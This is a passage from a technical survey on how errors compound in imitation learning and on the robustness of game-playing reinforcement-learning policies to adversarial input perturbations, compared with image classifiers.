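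With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100. This is also the most that a run of 100 steps can cost, so the bound is uninformative. If each error costs 1 and has no later effect, the expected total is 1, the same as for a classifier that labels 100 images with a 1% error rate. If the policy has an independent 1% chance of error at each step but never recovers from its first error, and so gets every later step wrong, the expected cost is about 37. At an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10, and the expected cost is about 4.9 if the policy never recovers and 0.1 if errors have no later effect.

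In some problems, errors do grow with the square of the run length. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but at test time it uses its own prediction. With a training error rate of 0.01 and 100 items, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, as it would if each slip made the learner get every item wrong until another slip corrected it.

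Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only in proportion to T:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTp$$

The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and doesn't depend on T, the length of the run. In a task with a trap, u can be as large as T, so the bound on the total cost can again grow with T².

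In this second bound, p is the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, rather than those the expert visits. A cloned policy might err 1% of the time on the expert's path and 50% of the time away from it, so good performance on recorded demonstrations doesn't guarantee a small p. To reduce p, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner runs its current policy, the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger worked better than copying demonstrations alone in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

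Later theoretical results for discrete actions are less alarming. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that training with the log-loss, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, can eliminate the harmful effect of run length in some settings.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

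The bounds above count how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. That works for a game with a few buttons, but a robot's motor commands are continuous, and a learned command almost never matches the expert's exactly. In an example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner estimates a smooth curve from n exact samples. Its average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n while the share of points it gets exactly right stays at zero. The error rate p is then 1, so the quadratic bound gives no useful guarantee.

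The result is worse when we measure the size of the error instead of counting errors. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of control tasks in which any smooth policy without memory, learned only from demonstrations, can end up after T steps with an error proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's own data. This holds even if the policy includes random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the state. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, although the growth stops at a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The earlier results were upper bounds, but this is a lower bound on the worst-case error, so a better way of learning from the same demonstrations can't avoid it unless it produces a different kind of policy.

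The result is surprising because these tasks look safe, since the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially whether the expert controls the system or nobody does. But two different systems produce identical demonstrations. Each system's expert keeps that system steady, but the same corrections would destabilise the other one. The demonstrations never show how the expert reacts in the one direction where the systems differ, so the learner has to guess.

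Simchowitz and colleagues explain the guess with a simpler system that has one number x as its state:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t$$

Here u is the action and ρ is a known number above 1, but the learner doesn't know whether ρ enters the dynamics with a plus or minus sign. Near zero, any smooth policy that takes no action at zero behaves like u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the state by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on the sign, and no value of k makes errors shrink under both signs. Suppose ρ is 1.1. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels an error immediately if the sign is plus, but multiplies it by −2.2 at every step if the sign is minus. With k = 0, errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step under either sign, so an error of 0.001 becomes about 14 after 100 steps.

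For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error grows as 2^T, again up to a cap, which multiplies it by about a thousand in ten steps. The result holds for every method of learning from demonstrations alone, including methods that produce policies with memory or arbitrary randomness.

They also simulated the stable construction. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in actual runs rose. Random actions did better over time than any of the learned policies, because the system damps random disturbances by itself. The simulation shows that accuracy on recorded inputs can improve while behaviour gets worse, but the task was built to be hard, so it doesn't show how often real robots behave this way.

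### Stability conditions that prevent growth

Errors stay small if the learned policy and the real system are stable together. The condition used in this work, exponential incremental stability, compares two runs of the same system with different starting states and different action disturbances. At each step, the effect of any earlier difference shrinks by a factor ρ, which is now below 1:

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t \|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t} \rho^{t-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

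The constant C allows an effect to grow at first before it shrinks. If a disturbance of size d is added to the action at every step, the total displacement never exceeds Cd/(1−ρ), however long the run. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this limit is 10d. If each effect grew by 5% per step instead, the displacement could reach 2,610d after 100 steps.

The same formula bounds how far an attacker can push the state. Suppose the policy has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its action changes by at most L times the change in its input. If an attacker shifts every observation by up to ε, each action changes by at most Lε, and the state is never more than CLε/(1−ρ) from its undisturbed path. This limit holds however many inputs are perturbed, though even a small displacement may ruin a task with little room for error.

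Simchowitz and colleagues prove a matching result for imitation. If the learned policy and the true system are stable together, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1−ρ) times the total action error on the expert's path. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 30, however long the run. However, a stable expert and a stable system don't guarantee that the learned policy will be stable too, as the two look-alike systems show.

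Better data can help prevent errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning avoids this growth if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a practical way to get such data. Random noise is added to the expert's commands in some of the demonstrations, but the commands the expert intended are recorded, so the learner sees how the expert recovers from small deviations. Under certain smoothness assumptions, this prevents exponential growth even if the system is unstable without control. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't require the expert to keep correcting the learner.

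The other remedy they analyse is action chunking, a common method in robotics. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before taking another observation. If the system is stable without feedback, a long enough chunk keeps the error in use within a constant multiple of the training error, regardless of run length. During each chunk, the system's own stability shrinks the error before the policy can react badly to it. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action does not have this effect. The method fails if the system is unstable without feedback, although many robot arms have low-level controllers that provide the necessary stability.

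### Does compounding error explain the benefit of action chunking?

Action chunking improves many real robot policies, so it can be used to test how much compounding error matters outside constructed examples. Two studies from August 2026 find that reducing compounding error explains only part of the improvement.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies on four simulated manipulation tasks and varied how many actions the robot executed per observation, from 1 to 15. The policies saw only the two most recent frames. When they learned from human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of actions worked best. When they learned from an automated expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could also see, executing one action at a time worked best on all four tasks. Compounding error alone would not predict this difference,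 since the policies trained on the automated expert also made mistakes that affected later steps.

Zeng and colleagues think the main cause is that human demonstrators rely on memory. For example, a person may pause before inserting a part. Two frames don't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy that sees only those frames may keep pausing or repeat the same alignment movement indefinitely. Executing a chunk of several actions in a row gets the policy past the ambiguous moment. When the team added hidden pauses and similar habits to the automated expert in a furniture-assembly task, longer chunks became useful again.

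Zeng and colleagues then tested compounding error on the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the automated expert, the policy did best when it executed four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best number of actions only slightly. Three rounds of a DAgger-like method, each adding 40 expert corrections, also had little effect on that number. These results come from one task, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues had found that chunking (executing several actions at a time) still helped on a tool-hanging task with an expert that used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this earlier experiment had too little data, or that keeping only the expert's successful runs introduced a hidden dependence on history.

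*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects in another way, by testing a delayed policy. This policy chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it can't benefit from having fewer chances to err. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, it matched or beat action chunking. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier, which fits Zeng and colleagues' view that human experts depend on the past.

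Lazzati and colleagues find that chunking reduces compounding error, but delayed policies often get enough of the same benefit. In other settings a delay alone was not enough, and they attribute chunking's remaining advantage to "implicit ensembling". A chunked policy learns to predict an action from observations of many ages, so it acts like a group of slightly different policies, which tends to be more robust than any single one. Running a chunked policy with a random delay at each step matched normal chunking in all their simulated and real-world tests.

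Neither study involved an attacker, so the results concern errors that policies make by themselves. Still, they are evidence against the idea that each extra decision based on fresh input necessarily makes a policy more fragile. In Zeng and colleagues' furniture task, with 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, the best two-frame policy executed six actions per decision and succeeded in 90.6% of runs. Policies that saw 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% while executing fewer than four actions per decision.

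## Theory of near-tied actions and policy smoothness

Errors can build up only after a perturbation changes an action, and some networks' actions are much easier to change than others'. How easy it is depends on how far the preferred output is ahead of the next one and how quickly the outputs change with the input.

### The smallest change that can alter a decision

A classifier and a DQN both choose the option with the largest output. Let g be the lead of the largest output over the second largest. For a classifier this is the margin between two labels, and for a DQN it is the action gap. Suppose every output has Lipschitz constant L, so that an input change of size δ moves it by at most Lδ. The change can then lower the top output by at most Lδ and raise the runner-up by at most Lδ, which closes at most 2Lδ of the lead. The decision can't change unless

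$$\delta \ge \frac{g}{2L}$$

Suppose a classifier scores an image 8 for "ship" and 3 for "truck", and L is 50. No perturbation smaller than 5/100 = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, can change the label. For a Q-network playing the Atari game Seaquest, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average action gap of about 0.04 and an average state value of about 15. With the same L, the guarantee for a state with the average gap covers only perturbations smaller than 0.04/100 = 0.0004, or about a tenth of one brightness level.

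An L of 50 is plausible for images. When the budget caps the change to each pixel, L is the sum of the effects of all the pixels, so in a stack of four Pong frames an average effect of 0.0018 per pixel is enough to reach 50.

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, prove a tighter version by adapting a robustness score for classifiers. For each alternative action a, they divide its gap g_a by the Lipschitz constant L_a of that gap, then take the smallest quotient. L_a is never more than 2L, and is much less if the two outputs tend to rise and fall together.

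Either radius gives a guarantee for small perturbations but poorly predicts the effects of larger ones. In Cartpole, Yang and colleagues estimated nearly equal average radii (0.169 and 0.171) for DQNs under attacks on 10% and 20% of observations. Yet 62% of the actions matched the clean ones in the first case and only 10% in the second.

### Why Q-learning leaves small gaps

Sun and colleagues argue that the usual training losses make a DQN's radius much smaller than a classifier's. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. With two labels and a margin m in favour of the right one, the loss is

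$$\ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

This loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by widening the margin, even on images the classifier already gets right.

A DQN instead learns by minimizing the squared difference between its value estimate and a target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If two actions have true values of 15.00 and 14.96, the loss is lowest when the network outputs those numbers. Lowering the second estimate to 10 would make the decision more robust to input perturbations but add a squared error of about 25.

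True gaps are often small because a Q-value measures the return from taking one action and then following the policy as usual. If the policy can correct a wrong action at the next step, the return is almost the same either way. The effect is strongest when decisions are frequent. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, used a simulated bicycle with a decision every hundredth of a second. A typical successful run took 50,000 or more decisions, so one wrong push of the handlebars barely affected the return.

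Sun and colleagues also suggest that policies are fragile because their networks are small. The standard DQN has five layers, while some image classifiers have about a hundred. They cite Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks can be more robust. But network size can't explain much of the result of their comparison between a Pong DQN and a CIFAR-10 classifier, because the two networks had similar architectures.

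The argument about losses applies only to networks that estimate values. Many policies output action probabilities directly and are trained with a different loss, so actions with similar true values may not get similar probabilities.

### Is a DQN as smooth as a classifier?

Sun and colleagues infer a smaller radius from smaller gaps by assuming that the Lipschitz constants of the two networks "do not differ too much". This assumption is the weak point of the argument, because the radius depends on the size of the gap relative to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten makes both the gap and L ten times as large, but leaves the radius and every decision unchanged.

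Cross-entropy training can widen a classifier's margin without making it more robust. Multiplying the weights of the last layer by ten turns a margin of 5 into a margin of 50 and lowers the loss from 0.0067 to practically zero, but the classifier is no harder to attack. A wide margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if it didn't come from making the logits change faster with the input. The scale of Q-values is just as arbitrary, since it depends on how many points the game awards.

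Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether small gaps between action values explain why learning fails at low discount factors. In a chain of 50 states, they multiplied all rewards by 100, which made the gaps 100 times as large. In a separate test, they added 100 to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. Neither change significantly affected performance.

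The Seaquest figures may also overstate the policy's fragility. Most of the value of 15 is common to all the actions, so comparing the gap of 0.04 with it can mislead. A perturbation that makes the whole situation look better or worse could move every Q-value by about the same amount. Each output would then have a large Lipschitz constant, while the differences between outputs would have small ones. If L were 50 for each output but only 1 for the gap, Yang and colleagues' version of the radius would be 0.04 instead of 0.0004.

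The loss-function argument gives a good reason to expect small gaps in DQNs, but it doesn't show that their radii are small. Showing that requires measuring the ratio of gap to steepness or attacking the networks directly. Sun and colleagues attacked their networks and found that the DQN was much easier to change.

### Near-ties are easy to confuse but cost little

A small gap also means the two actions are worth nearly the same. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) point out in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that confusing the best action with another is likely when the gap is small, but the loss is then small too. Mistakes are less likely when the gap is large, but the loss is larger. On a standard image test, by contrast, every wrong label counts equally, however narrow the margin was.

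The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, makes this precise. Let π be the clean policy and π′ the policy as it behaves under attack. In the form given by *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022), the lemma is

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

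The average is over the states the attacked policy visits, with later states weighted less, and over the actions it takes there. The quantity in brackets is what the policy gains or loses by taking action a once and then behaving normally.

The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) follows one run of the attacked policy. At step t, the expected bracket equals the expected value of

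$$r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

If we multiply this by γ^t and sum over all the steps, the γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and so on through the run. This leaves the attacked policy's return minus V(s₀), the clean policy's value at the start.

Suppose now that an attack only ever swaps the clean action for one whose true value is at most 0.01 lower. Each bracket is then at least −0.01, so the total loss is at most

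$$\frac{0.01}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.01}{0.01} = 1$$

at γ = 0.99. This holds even if the attack changes every action in the run. With rewards between −1 and 1, values range over 200 points, so an action change rate of 100% would cost at most 0.5% of the range. Zhang and colleagues' bound, which uses only the change in action probabilities, gives no information in this case. The lemma also accounts for compounding, because it counts losses in whatever states the attacked policy reaches. It works like the number u in Ross and colleagues' bound for imitation learning, which measures the cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over afterwards.

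Small losses can still add up. If an attack in Seaquest made the policy lose 0.04 in value at every step, the total loss at γ = 0.99 would be 4, or 27% of an average state value of 15. Without discounting, the total loss is the sum of the value lost at each step. Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered a Pong DQN's score by 42 points, which would average 0.042 points per decision if the game lasted 1,000 decisions. The drop could come from many slightly worse actions or from a few decisive ones.

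Farahmand and colleagues use the same reasoning to train policies. One can train an ordinary classifier to predict the best action in each state, but its loss counts all mistakes equally. If a simple policy can be right in only one of two states, with gaps of 0.01 and 5, the loss is the same whichever state it gets right. Farahmand and colleagues instead weight each mistake by its estimated gap, and warn that equal weights can produce surprisingly bad policies.

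Classifiers sometimes face near-ties too. If 51% of people would call a blurred picture a cat and 49% a dog, answering "dog" instead of "cat" lowers expected accuracy on that picture by only two percentage points. But most test sets give each image a single label, so a classifier loses all credit for an image when an attack changes its correct answer.

### When the objection fails

An attack can exploit a small gap between two actions' estimated values even when the true gap, which determines the loss, is large. If a network estimates two actions at 5.00 and 4.99 but the second is really worth 0, a tiny perturbation could swap them and lose 5 points. If every estimate is within Λ of the truth, a swap between actions with an estimated gap ĝ reduces the return by at most ĝ + 2Λ. At γ = 0.99, the estimation errors alone could therefore contribute as much as 200Λ to the loss over a run.

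More training doesn't necessarily remove such errors. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies policies that choose actions by scoring them with a learned value function and a model of the environment. In one constructed three-step task, learning is exact except that the scores are off by η, and the policy's loss stays near or above 2γη however long training continues.

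The objection also fails if the perturbation is strong enough to force a bad action and not merely the runner-up. An attack with budget ε can close an estimated gap of up to 2Lε, which is 0.39 per step for L = 50 and ε = 1/255. Even with perfect estimates, the lemma then allows a loss of 39 at γ = 0.99, or about a fifth of the full range. In Sun and colleagues' Pong test, the attack could produce an action picked at random from the alternatives, so it was not limited to near-ties in the network's ranking. The test did not measure return, so it does not show whether those actions would have lost points.

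The near-tie objection is therefore strongest for very small perturbations and accurate networks.

### How often small gaps occur

The damage also depends on how many states have small gaps. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far from correct. The explanation relies on a condition that Farahmand and colleagues later stated as

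$$P(0 < \text{gap} \le t) \le c\,t^{\zeta}$$

for every threshold t. A larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. With c = 1, at most 1% of states have a gap between 0 and 0.01 if ζ = 1, and at most 0.01% do if ζ = 2. Farahmand proved that if the value estimates are off by at most Λ, the loss grows no faster than Λ to the power 1 + ζ. One factor of Λ comes from the cost of each mistake, and the rest comes from how rarely the gaps are small enough for a mistake to happen.

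Kolomeytsev extends this analysis to policies whose scores change during training. An error of size Λ in the scores can change the chosen action only where the gap is at most 2Λ. If the share of states with a gap of at most t is no more than Ct^α, the average one-step loss is at most

$$C\,(2\Lambda)^{1+\alpha}$$

Kolomeytsev also constructs an example that attains this exponent, so no better one is possible without further assumptions. (Other ways of averaging the loss give a somewhat smaller exponent.)

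The theorem is about learning errors, but it also applies to input perturbations, because they shift every output by at most Lε. With Λ = Lε, a perturbation can change only decisions with gaps of at most 2Lε, which is the gap/(2L) radius applied to all states at once. If 2Lε = 0.01 and C = α = 1, at most 1% of decisions can change, and the average loss per step is at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the 0.01 that a single state could lose.

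This average is over a fixed set of states, but an attacker could steer the policy towards states where small gaps are common. Kolomeytsev needs extra conditions on which states the finished policy visits to extend the result to whole runs. The exponent is also an assumption about the task, and nothing guarantees that it is large in Pong or Seaquest.

Gap sizes can vary enormously within one task. If the only reward is at the end of a long corridor and γ = 0.9, the gap 50 steps away is about 0.5% of the gap next to the reward, because discounting shrinks both action values. Van Seijen and colleagues think this unevenness, rather than small gaps as such, makes learning with low discount factors difficult. It would also make the policy far easier for an attacker to disturb in distant states, unless the network's outputs are also flatter there.

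### Training rules that widen the gap

Some training rules deliberately increase the action gap without changing which action is best. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating gives an immediate reward but has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state. Suppose abstaining is better by 0.01. Eating once and abstaining from then on reduces expected return by that amount. But an agent that confuses the two actions once will probably do so again, and always eating reduces expected return by 0.01/(1 − γ/2), or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

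Their "consistent Bellman operator" builds this repetition into the learning target. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the target assumes that the agent repeats the action instead of switching to the best one. In the example, this almost doubles the gap. They also analyse an older rule called advantage learning, which subtracts a fraction α of each action's shortfall at every update:

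$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \alpha\left[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here 𝒯Q is the ordinary Q-learning target. The best action has no shortfall, so its value eventually settles at the same level as in ordinary Q-learning. Every gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is ten when α = 0.9. In tests on 60 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues found that replacing only DQN's learning rule with one of these gap-increasing rules produced significantly better agents.

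Advantage learning widens the gaps between action values to protect against errors in the estimated values, and wider gaps do help against errors of a fixed size. But in the exact solution, it multiplies every gap and that gap's Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so Yang and colleagues' radius g_a/L_a doesn't change. The policy still changes its action at the same inputs, so it is no more robust to input perturbations. A real network could become more robust if its own irregularities grow less than the gaps do, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

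Wider gaps can also slow learning. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) shows that if the network currently assigns the wrong action the highest value, advantage learning increases that action's lead. On a chain of 11 states, ordinary updates reached the best policy after 78 rounds and ended with an average gap of 1.65. Advantage learning needed 138 rounds and ended with an average gap of 163.33. The paper's clipped version, which widens a gap only when another action's value is close to the best, needed 113 rounds and ended with an average gap of 15.71.

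Van Seijen and colleagues instead make the gaps more even by learning on a logarithmic scale. Robust training can also target the decision directly. Zhang and colleagues penalise a DQN when a perturbation within the budget lets another action overtake the preferred one or come too close to it.

### Smooth policies in unstable environments

Continuous actions have no gap between the top two choices for a perturbation to close, and the Lipschitz constant only limits how much a perturbation can change the action. A smaller constant is safer in some tasks. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compared two Pong policies, an ordinary network and one with a built-in limit on its Lipschitz constant. The limited policy lost only when the random noise was strong enough to make the game hard for a person, or when the attack was highly structured. Slight image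 noise should rarely change the best action in Pong, so a policy can safely ignore it.

But smoothness only limits how much the action changes, and the effect of that change depends on the environment. A policy can also be too smooth to keep an unstable system under control.

Take a system whose state x grows by 10% per step if nobody intervenes. The policy should keep x near zero, and it pushes back by k times the observed state:

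$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - k\,(x_t + e_t), \qquad |e_t| \le \varepsilon$$

Here e is the attacker's change to the observation, with |e| ≤ ε, and k is the policy's Lipschitz constant. Without an attack, each step multiplies x by 1.1 − k. If |1.1 − k| < 1 and x starts at zero, the worst attack can push |x| toward kε/(1 − |1.1 − k|) but not past it.

| Lipschitz constant k | Multiplier per step without an attack | Limit on the distance from zero under attack |
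|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | None |
| 0.11 | 0.99 | 11ε |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2ε |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1ε |
| 2 | −0.9 | 20ε |

The smoothest policy in the table is the most fragile. At k = 0.05, an attack barely changes the action, but the policy is too weak to correct the resulting error, which grows 131-fold in 100 steps. At k = 1.1, the action responds 22 times as strongly to the same perturbation, but the state stays within 1.1ε of zero. A policy that reacts too strongly is also worse, because it overshoots. In the earlier bound CLε/(1 − ρ), ρ is the factor by which errors shrink at each step. Lowering the policy's constant L helps only if it doesn't push ρ towards 1.

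The environment can also be sensitive in itself. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, analyse a policy that considers every true state that could have produced its observation and picks the action with the best worst-case value. They bound the gap between its value under attack and the best value without one by

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

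where Δ is proportional to ε and increases with the Lipschitz constants of the rewards and of the transition probabilities. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,900, so the bound is very loose. But no neural network appears in it, and the smoothness that counts is the environment's own. Near the edge of a cliff, two almost identical positions can lead to completely different outcomes, and making the policy smoother doesn't change that.

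## Attack experiments on game-playing agents and on image classifiers

Some undefended game-playing policies lose their entire score under input perturbations too small to change a classifier's predictions on most test images. Others are about as robust as an ordinary classifier, or more so. The size of the gap also depends on the attack, because attacks borrowed from image classification can miss the perturbations that lower a policy's score most.

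### The first attacks on Atari policies

In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN, which estimates action values, and with TRPO and A3C, which both train a network to output action probabilities directly. All the policies used the same network architecture. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, kept at most three of the best, and averaged each result over ten runs.

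In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were the least robust on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the policies had the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the training. This fits the argument about DQNs and near-tied actions but doesn't test it. The samples were also small. For example, only one A3C policy for Seaquest was good enough to include.

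Later attacks mostly gave similar results for DQNs. Sun and colleagues attacked DQNs and policies trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, on five Atari games. In four of the games, the DQN lost a larger share of its score than the A2C policy, even though the perturbation budget was smaller for the DQN. In RoadRunner, the DQN fell from 46,278 points to 0 at ε = 0.0005, while the A2C policy fell from 34,367 to 2,773 at ε = 0.002. The exception was Seaquest, where the A2C policy lost almost all of its score, but with a budget ten times as large as the DQN's.

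The ranking of algorithms by fragility isn't fixed, though. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed a few pixels at a time and found that an A2C policy's score in Space Invaders fell faster than a DQN's. A result for DQNs is therefore weak evidence about policies in general.

Random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared the two on an A3C agent for Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, or about five brightness levels, hardly affected the score, but noise of up to 0.05 affected it badly. Adversarial perturbations made with FGSM lowered the score at sizes of 0.001 and 0.005.

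Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent chose in a small region around one frame. The map was a patchwork with no smooth border between actions, and it remained one after they merged Pong's six actions into the three that have different effects. Some of the patchwork may be due to chance, because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution and each point on the map shows the most common of only seven samples.

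### Ordinary classifiers at the nearest budgets

For undefended classifiers, *PDPGD* (2021) gives figures at slightly larger budgets. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 89.4% of 1,000 clean test images correctly. Under PGD with 500 steps and 100 random restarts, accuracy fell to 55.5% at ε = 1/255, 12.3% at 2.5/255 and 6.1% at 3/255. (The budgets come from an earlier attack paper by Croce and Hein (2019), *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.)

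Neither these figures nor Huang and colleagues' experiments include a classifier at ε = 0.001. Every perturbation allowed at 0.001 is also allowed at 1/255, so the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 0.001 should lie between 55.5% and 89.4%. It would lose at most 38% of its clean accuracy. This bound comes from a far more thorough attack than the single gradient step that often halved the Atari returns.

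*PDPGD* also measures the smallest change to each correctly labelled image that makes the classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.0054, or about 1.4 brightness levels. Sun and colleagues' targeted attack rarely fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of a similar size, but *PDPGD* counts any wrong label, not just a chosen one.

On Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photo collection with a few broad classes, the average smallest change was only 0.0018. *PDPGD* doesn't test the full 1,000-class version. With an average of 0.0018, at most about 46% of the correctly labelled images can need a change larger than ε = 1/255, or 0.0039. The classifier's clean accuracy is 94.9%, so its accuracy at 1/255 is at most about 44%, compared with 55.5% for the CIFAR-10 network.

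Classifiers also vary in fragility, but the most fragile policies fail under much smaller perturbations than either the CIFAR-10 or the Restricted ImageNet network. Sun and colleagues lowered a Pong DQN's score from a perfect 21 to the minimum of −21 at ε = 0.0002, a twentieth of a brightness level. That budget is 27 times smaller than the average change needed on CIFAR-10 and 9 times smaller than on Restricted ImageNet.

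### How the choice of attack changes the answer

Sun and colleagues also trained an undefended A2C agent for BankHeist, an Atari game about robbing banks and avoiding the police. It averaged 1,228 points over 50 clean runs. They then tried five kinds of perturbation on it:

| Perturbation | Aim | Score at ε = 1/255 | Score at ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 1,223 | 1,064 |
| SA-RL | Lowest return, learned as a change to every pixel | 1,132 | 928 |
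| MaxDiff | Largest change in action probabilities | 1,095 | 913 |
| MinBest | Lower probability for the preferred action | 972 | 697 |
| PA-AD | Lowest return, learned as a change to the action probabilities | 436 | 284 |

MinBest, Huang and colleagues' attack, is the closest to an ordinary attack on a classifier. With perturbations of at most 1/255, it leaves the agent with 79% of its clean score, while PGD leaves the CIFAR-10 network with 62% of its clean accuracy. The agent looks more robust than the network in this comparison, but it looks more fragile under PA-AD, which leaves it with 36% of its clean score.

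At ε = 3/255, the undefended agent holds up better than the undefended classifier, and this no longer depends on which attack is used on the agent. The agent keeps 57% of its score under MinBest and 23% under PA-AD, while the classifier keeps only 7% of its accuracy. These percentages treat zero as the floor for both score and accuracy. The agent may have had an easier test, because Sun and colleagues computed perturbations for undefended agents with a single FGSM step.

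### Why a borrowed attack can understate the damage

On a standard image test, an attacker only needs to make the right label unlikely. MinBest applies the same aim to a policy by making its best action unlikely. This works less well because MinBest ignores how harmful the wrong action is and how it affects later steps.

In a hypothetical task, a policy chooses a door and then a button. The left door leads to a room where the correct button gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives nothing. The right door leads to a room where both buttons give 6. An undisturbed policy goes left and receives 10. MinBest changes the first decision, so the policy goes right and receives 6 whichever button it presses. A better attacker leaves the first decision alone and changes the second, so the policy presses the wrong button and receives nothing.

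Pushing the policy towards the action with the lowest Q-value fails here too. Q-values are calculated for normal play after the action, which makes them 10 for left and 6 for right, so this attack also sends the policy right. Sun and colleagues use small constructed tasks to prove that none of four common types of step-by-step attack is guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbations.

PA-AD splits the attack into two parts. The "director" is a network trained by reinforcement learning to minimize the agent's long-term reward. For each state, it chooses the direction in which to shift the agent's action probabilities. The "actor", which is not trained, then computes a perturbation within ε that shifts the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.

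The split makes learning much easier, since an Atari game has at most 18 actions but each input contains thousands of pixel values. SA-RL is also trained to minimize the agent's return, but it has to learn a change for every pixel, and in BankHeist it did little more damage than random noise. An attack trained to minimize return can therefore still be weak if the learning is too hard, and even under PA-AD the agent's scores may be higher than in the true worst case.

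No fixed correction converts an agent's score under the MinBest attack into its worst-case score. For a DQN agent playing Boxing at ε = 0.001, the score was 96 without an attack, 95 under MaxDiff, 53 under MinBest and 19 under PA-AD. For an A2C agent playing Seaquest at ε = 0.005, MaxDiff was much stronger than MinBest. The score fell from 1,752 to 46 under MaxDiff, 356 under MinBest and 4 under PA-AD.

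Good attacks on an undefended classifier give much more similar results. On the CIFAR-10 network in *PDPGD*, three methods found average smallest changes between 0.0054 and 0.0057. Only DeepFool, a fast but rough method, gave a much larger value, 0.0077. The methods search in different ways, but they all have the same goal of changing the label.

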